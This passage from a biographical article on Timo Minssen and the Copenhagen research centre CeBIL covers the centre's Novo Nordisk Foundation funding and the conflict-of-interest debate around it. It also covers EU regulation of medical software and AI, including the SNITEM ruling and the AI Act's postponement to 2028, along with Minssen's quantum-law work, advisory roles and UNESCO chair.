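In November 2026, CeBIL's *Research* page listed four ongoing projects besides Inter-CeBIL. CLASSICA is an EU-funded project on an AI tool for cancer surgeons, and REPACT is a three-year collaboration with the Danish Medicines Agency on clinical trials designed around patients. The other two are about intellectual property licensing for vaccine production and a human right to menstrual health.

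### A funder that controls a drug company

CeBIL studies how governments should regulate, reward and price medicines. Its largest named grants come from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose wealth depends on the drug company Novo Nordisk. The company has an interest in what CeBIL concludes on many of these questions, such as how long exclusivity should last or when generic drugs may enter the market.

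CeBIL calls its research "scientifically independent" and names other funders, including EU Horizon programmes, Danish research funds and Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. Minssen used the same phrase in 2023 when he thanked the foundation for its trust. That remark appears in Copenhagen's and Cambridge's versions of the announcement but not in the foundation's. An editor may have cut the passage for length, since it also contained his thanks to colleagues and the faculty.

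The phrase does not explain who chose the research topics or whether the foundation sees papers before publication. The announcements give the amount, duration and aims of each grant, but not how the foundation selected CeBIL or what conditions it set. In Uniavisen's *Foundation cash is tying up the university's funding for free research* (2018), Steffen Pierini Lüders, then the foundation's head of communications, said that it awards research grants in open competition and wants every cost to appear in the budget. At the time, universities could claim up to five per cent of a grant for financial management. These spending rules do not address what researchers may conclude.

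Forskerforum's *Fondenes milliardgaver skaber ulige forskningsvilkår* (2025) draws on a list of 6,335 ongoing University of Copenhagen projects with DKK 27.4 billion in outside funding. The Novo Nordisk Foundation provided DKK 12.2 billion of this, or about 44 per cent. The second CeBIL grant equals roughly 0.4 per cent of the foundation's contribution.

The foundation's annual grants rose from almost DKK 3.9 billion in 2018 to nearly DKK 10.1 billion in 2024, thanks to Novo Nordisk's diabetes and weight-loss drugs, according to Devex's *How Novo Nordisk's profits are reshaping global health funding*.

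Danish academics were already arguing about this when CeBIL began. In spring 2017 the university's board chose Mads Krogsgaard Thomsen, Novo Nordisk's head of research and development, as its chair. By June 2026 he was running the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to B.T.'s *Novo-fond vil hjælpe fedmeforskere med at få midler på markedet* (2026).

Uniavisen's *Friends with benefits* (2017) collected views on his appointment. Allan Randrup Thomsen, a medical professor at the university, compared the university's position to that of Finland next to Russia, independent but always obliged to take its neighbour into account. Jørgen Grønnegård Christensen, a political scientist at Aarhus, saw no major problem, because a chair cannot act alone and there are rules on conflicts of interest. Others hoped a strong company would help protect the university from political interference.

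In the same article, Johan Tufte-Kristensen, who was finishing a doctorate on these rules, noted that company law separates the foundation from Novo Nordisk. He did not think this separation settles whether someone has a conflict of interest, because the foundation owns the company. He was discussing the board chair, but his reasoning also weakens any defence of CeBIL that rests on the money coming from the foundation rather than the company.

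Heine Andersen, an emeritus professor at Copenhagen who writes on academic freedom, told Forskerforum that a foundation could influence research without giving any instructions. He said researchers avoid subjects that might embarrass a foundation or produce unwelcome results, because they will need its money again. Søren Nedergaard, the foundation's chief operating officer, replied in the same issue that it awards grants based on quality and effect. He said it recognises the responsibility its size brings and regularly asks universities and researchers for their views.

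Researchers know fairly little about who is right. Anne Skorkjær Binderkrantz, a political scientist who helps lead a national inquiry into power in Denmark, told Forskerforum that there is surprisingly little research on how the foundations make decisions. On 23 November 2026, she and three colleagues argued in Politiken's *Gavernes magt* that large private foundations distribute money mostly through networks and that this challenges democracy. Their opening example was a DKK 10 billion contribution from the Novo Nordisk Foundation to a national plan for farming and nature, which the parties settled within weeks and without public debate.

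Neither Forskerforum's article nor the two in Uniavisen mentions CeBIL. The critics mostly have in mind the foundation's large health science centres, the most expensive of which, a vaccine centre, received DKK 1.8 billion. But Andersen's argument about future funding fits a small centre well. Six of the ten Copenhagen researchers listed for Inter-CeBIL are postdocs or doctoral students, who usually have temporary contracts, and the grant ends in 2028. If the foundation did affect their work, they might avoid some research questions, and a funding disclosure in a paper could not reveal that.

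The published research plans give some evidence in both directions. CeBIL lists several topics that a drug company might not want studied, such as fair pricing, the use of divisional patents (patents split off from an earlier application) and delays to generic competition. One question in the Cambridge study was whether the law should abolish one type of drug patent. The plans also contain repeated warnings that overregulation could harm the Danish and European pharmaceutical industry, and they include a competitive industry as a goal. The lists of topics do not show which side the finished papers take.

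Minssen called for exclusivity outside patent law in 2010 and again in 2016, before the foundation gave him the first CeBIL grant, so the money did not create that view. His view could still have helped him get the grant, because a funder can favour researchers who already agree with it about the problem.

The potential conflict is most direct in the antibiotics research. The current programme plans to study push and pull incentives "in close collaboration" with several funds, including Novo Holdings' Repair fund, which invests in companies developing treatments for resistant infections. The foundation controls Novo Nordisk through Novo Holdings. If governments adopted generous pull incentives, companies in the Repair fund's portfolio could receive the payments. The fund's experience makes it a useful source on why antibiotic companies run out of money, but it also has a financial stake in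 what the researchers recommend.

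## Medical AI, advisory roles and the UNESCO chair (2018–2026)

One of the studies CeBIL planned in 2018 was about medical algorithms whose reasoning doctors cannot follow. Until then Minssen had written mostly about who may own an invention and how the law should reward its developer. Medical AI also raised the questions of who must check a product before doctors use it and who pays if it harms a patient.

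By 2020 Minssen was publishing regularly on medical software and AI. Lund University's list of his work for that year includes four publications on the subject, as well as a book on trade secrets and articles on sending health data to the United States and sharing clinical trial data. These subjects overlap because AI developers need patient data and can keep an algorithm secret instead of patenting it.

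Minssen co-wrote all four publications. He wrote a 42-page chapter, *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Artificial Intelligence-Driven Health Care*, with Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen. The three also wrote *Regulatory responses to medical machine learning* with Mateo Aboy and Nicholson Price, and an article on the EU's AI strategy with Theodoros Evgeniou. The remaining article is about a court ruling on prescribing software.

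### Prescribing software and the SNITEM ruling

Philips France sold ICCA, a program for intensive care and anaesthesia. A doctor enters the patient's data and the intended prescription, and the program checks for contraindications, drug interactions and dosing errors. ICCA carried the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to EU law and allows its maker to sell it in every member state. France nevertheless required prescribing software to have a second certificate from its national health authority. Philips and SNITEM, a trade body for medical device companies, asked France's highest administrative court to annul this requirement, and the court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

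The Court's ruling of 7 December 2017 was its first on stand-alone software as a medical device, according to Bristows' *The CJEU's first decision on standalone software as a medical device* (2017). The French government had argued that ICCA was in effect a database of patient records, drug prices and generic versions of drugs.

The Court disagreed. Minssen, Mimler and Mak explain in *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device* that it considered the software's purpose and how the software acts. The manufacturer must intend the software for a medical use such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, but the Court held that the software need not act directly in or on the human body. A program that only gives information to a doctor can therefore qualify as a medical device.

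Suppose a patient takes a blood thinner and the doctor wants to add a painkiller that increases the risk of bleeding. A program that compares the two drugs and warns the doctor is a medical device, because it uses the patient's data to produce new information for the treatment. A program that stores the patient's prescriptions and displays them on request is not, even if the doctor could spot the same danger by reading the list. If one product does both, the ruling covers only the warning function.

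The case resembles *Mayo*, in which American judges had to decide whether a company could own a method that also turned a patient's data into advice about a dose. The European judges had to decide which safety rules applied to a product that did this.

On 12 July 2018 the French court struck down the second certificate for the functions that count as a medical device. One objection is that a country that finds the European checks too weak can no longer add its own. The French judges pointed out that EU law already lets a country restrict or withdraw a device that endangers patients. But the authority must then show the danger, whereas a certificate puts the burden of proof on the company.

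Minssen and colleagues welcomed the ruling as useful guidance for a growing market. They also wrote that the Court had turned the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on medical software into binding case law. That seems too strong, since the Court cited the guidelines to confirm its own reading of the directive, and the parts it did not discuss are still non-binding.

They were more critical of how much depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose. The 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, which has since replaced the directive, adds software for predicting disease but still exempts software for lifestyle and well-being. Two wristbands with the same heart sensor can therefore fall under different rules if one is marketed for medical use and the other for fitness. Minssen and his co-authors expected the uncertainty to continue, especially where companies try to avoid device law or patients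 use a product in ways the maker did not intend. One argument for the test is that a company needs to know before launch which rules apply and cannot control what every customer does. That argument is weaker if the company can see that many customers use its product for medical purposes.

The article also raised the question of liability without answering it. If ICCA approved a dose ten times too high and the doctor gave it, the patient could blame the doctor for relying on the program, and the doctor could blame Philips for the missing warning. The CE mark does not settle how the doctor and Philips should share the cost. The case for making a manufacturer share responsibility is stronger when its program does more to shape the doctor's decision. The French government had said that such software is used only after the doctor has chosen a treatment, but the Court's adviser, the Advocate General,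 found that it helps determine the right prescription.

### Language models without a fixed purpose

A test based on the maker's purpose works poorly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people can use one model for almost anything. Minssen, Vayena and Cohen discussed these models in *The Challenges for Regulating Medical Use of ChatGPT* (2023), a two-page article in the medical journal JAMA addressed to regulators worldwide. It covered privacy, device regulation, competition, intellectual property, cybersecurity and liability. Minssen's work at CeBIL already included device law, competition and intellectual property.

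A year later he returned to the problem of purpose with Aboy and Effy Vayena, a professor at ETH Zurich. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Aboy, Minssen and Vayena, 2024) gives the example of a device that analyses medical images to diagnose a disease. Its manufacturer adds another company's general-purpose language model so that the device can explain the result in ordinary words. The model's developer may never have planned for its use in a diagnostic product, and the manufacturer may know little about how the developer trained it.

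Stephen Gilbert and colleagues, specialists in digital health and regulation, gave a simpler answer in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. According to DiMe's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), the notice for a discussion of their article, they argue that a language model becomes a medical device when it is used in medical decision-making, and that regulators must treat it as one. This works well for the imaging device, because its manufacturer sells the whole product for diagnosis, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot. Patients ask chatbots about their symptoms, but under *SNITEM* a product's status depends on what its manufacturer intends, and a company can say that its chatbot is not for medical use. Gilbert and his colleagues' approach would close this gap only if regulators also considered how people use the product.

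### What the AI Act adds for medical devices

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, which include much of medical AI. Aboy and colleagues asked what the Act means for companies that already have to follow medical device law.

A company that sells software for finding signs of stroke in brain scans already needs a technical file, a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale under device law. The AI Act also requires the company to describe how it designed and trained the system, and to check whether the data are biased and whether they suit the places where hospitals will use the software. The system must keep automatic logs and allow human oversight, and the company must disclose the system's accuracy. The Act lets the company add all this to its existing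 file and quality system instead of creating separate procedures.

Aboy and his co-authors still feared that the combination would be hard on small companies, because similar words may mean different things in the two laws and a start-up cannot afford a large regulatory department. They cited a 2023 study by Carl and Hochmann in which device makers described the 2017 regulation as costly and unclear, and smaller ones saw it as a threat to their existence. Those companies would benefit from lighter rules, and their experience of the older law cannot show what the AI Act will do. Aboy and his co-authors also gave a reason for more optimism, since many AI developers already follow the technical practices that the Act requires, and compliance may help them win the trust of doctors and patients.

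The second concern in the article was a shortage of notified bodies, the organisations that check higher-risk products before sale. There were too few for the 2017 regulation, and the EU had to extend its deadlines. Aboy and colleagues expected the AI Act to make the shortage worse, partly because they thought even Class I devices, the lowest-risk category, would need a notified body if they contained AI. Manufacturers can normally certify most Class I devices themselves.

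They were probably wrong about Class I, because elsewhere in the same article they say the high-risk category covers products that must already undergo an outside assessment, which most Class I devices do not. *Navigating the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act for Healthcare*, a separate article with a similar title, links high-risk status to Class IIa and above. The shortage could still be serious, because about three quarters of AI devices on the market are for radiology, and nearly all of those are in the higher classes.

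Aboy and his co-authors also doubted that a fixed law could keep up with AI. The first draft of the Act, from 2021, did not deal with generative AI, and legislators added it only because the negotiations took so long. Aboy and his colleagues contrasted the Act with the approach of the United Kingdom, which had asked its existing regulators to apply broad principles within their own fields. Britain has since drafted device rules that would let manufacturers set out future software changes in advance, along with how they will assess them (Roussanov, Roy and colleagues, 2026, in *Virtual and Digital Health Digest*). That would suit AI products that developers update often. British companies that sell in the EU must still comply with the AI Act, so the looser approach mainly helps them at home.

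In *The EU passes the AI Act*, Gilbert (2024) agreed that much of the text was ambiguous and that its fit with device law was uncertain. But he expected standards, guidelines and national laws to clarify it, and remained optimistic that the EU would implement it well.

### Postponement to 2028

The standards that Gilbert was counting on came late. Under the original Act, the high-risk duties for medical devices were to apply from August 2027. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. Parliament endorsed the agreement on 16 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The agreement is now in force as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm CMS gives the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028.

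According to the new regulation, the delay was due to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This supports the warning in the 2024 article that companies could be ready before the institutions they depend on.

The regulation also partly addresses the complaint about double rules by allowing the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Another change narrows the definition of a safety component, one of the concepts used to decide whether an AI system is high-risk. AI no longer counts as a safety component merely because it is inside a regulated product. Aboy and colleagues had treated even a minor AI component of a medical device as high-risk, so that part of their analysis now needs revision.

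Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, warned after the May agreement that the extra year might be too short to designate enough of its members for AI and complete the assessments, as Roussanov and colleagues report. It also stressed that the AI Act would continue to apply directly to medical devices.

A separate reform, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, could change that. It would simplify device law and amend the AI Act's list of related product laws. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, but the warning also reflects the main objection to removing duplicate rules, that device law may not cover everything the AI Act does, such as effects on fundamental rights. The European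 Parliament planned to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

In January 2025, CeBIL researchers argued in *Nature Medicine* that difficulties with EU data protection law and fragmented regulation were holding back personalised medicine. The centre also took part in a Harvard Bill of Health blog symposium on AI in medicine, which ended in November 2025.

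### CLASSICA and quantum technology

The CLASSICA project ("Validating AI in Classifying Cancer in Real-Time Surgery") raises legal questions about medical software used during surgery. Minssen lists himself as its co-principal investigator on his University of Copenhagen profile. Louise Druedahl worked on it as a postdoc alongside her research for CeBIL. The project's EU grant also supported the JAMA article on language models.

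A tool that helps a surgeon tell cancer from healthy tissue during an operation would easily meet the *SNITEM* test, since it produces information about a particular patient for treatment. Liability is harder to determine, because if the tool classifies a tumour as healthy and the surgeon leaves it in place, a court must decide how far the surgeon was entitled to trust the tool. An operating surgeon has less time to check the answer than a doctor writing a prescription. Minssen's profile also names him as principal investigator of AI@Care, a project on algorithmic bias in health care.

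His other new field was quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of very small particles for computing, sensing and communication. He was co-principal investigator of the former Quantum Law Project at Lund, and in 2024 became a TUM Global Visiting Professor at the Technical University of Munich. According to a Stanford Law School speaker biography, he studied the governance of AI and quantum technologies there, and worked with colleagues in Cambridge on intellectual property and regulation in the quantum field. In May 2026 CeBIL announced the first volume of an interdisciplinary book, *Quantum Technology Governance: Law and Regulation*.

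The 2024 article on the AI Act suggests a reason for caution here. If legislators could not foresee generative AI three years before they adopted the Act, they are unlikely to write good detailed rules for quantum devices that nobody has built. It is still useful for lawyers to study the field, because companies and universities are already making decisions about patents and secrecy that will affect who can use the technology later.

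### Advisory and editorial roles

According to his profile, Minssen advises the World Health Organization, the World Intellectual Property Organization, the European Commission, national governments and companies. His National Law Review biography adds the OECD. His Stanford biography lists advice on studies of health and the life sciences, digital health, open science and responses to pandemics. These biographies do not include what he recommended or whether anyone followed it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation credited similar advice to the CeBIL programme as a whole.

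According to CeBIL, Minssen gave a webinar on 13 March 2025 about CeBIL's biosolutions research and *Emerging Biotechnologies in EU: Foresight for Policy*, a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. CeBIL's announcement does not specify what he contributed to the study.

Since 2019 he has also been a part-time senior advisor at the law firm X-officio, according to his profile and biographies. He advises research infrastructures and their business partners on law and governance. This work is close to his earlier academic work on biobanks and on the neutron and X-ray facilities near Copenhagen.

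According to his Stanford biography, he sits on the scientific advisory boards of the Munich Intellectual Property Law Center and the Copenhagen Centre for Regulatory Sciences. In February 2025 he joined the editorial board of the intellectual property journal JIPLP. He says he has also reviewed articles for journals including *Science*, *The Lancet* and *PLOS Biology*.

### The right to science

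In 2025 Minssen became co-holder of the UNESCO Chair in the Right to Science at the University of Copenhagen. Helle Porsdam, a professor of history and cultural rights, has held the chair, the university's first from UNESCO, since 2017. The university's *UNESCO Chair in the Right to Science* describes the chair's work as research, publications and events, including a study group with Cambridge and Harvard.

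The right to science appears in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Article 15(1) of the covenant combines three rights: to take part in cultural life, to benefit from scientific progress, and to have one's interests as an author protected. The chair studies science diplomacy and how these three rights relate to one another. Porsdam also sees the right to science as a defence of the freedom to question and share scientific ideas when people dismiss established facts as fake news.

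For a patent lawyer, the difficult part of the right to science is reconciling the public's benefit from science with protection for those who produce it. A company may develop a drug because it can patent it, but while the patent lasts, the price may keep the drug from patients who need it. The right to science gives those patients a claim, but it doesn't settle how long exclusivity should last or who should pay for the next drug. Minssen's proposals for exclusivity after clinical trials and CeBIL's work on paying for antibiotics separately from sales are attempts to answer those questions.

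UNESCO extended the chair in 2025, and the university marked the extension with an event on 18 November. According to CeBIL's programme (2025), the philosopher Michela Massimi of the University of Edinburgh spoke on local knowledge and the right to participate in science, and Minssen responded as co-chair. Her topic relates to the biobank project's work with families in Pakistan.
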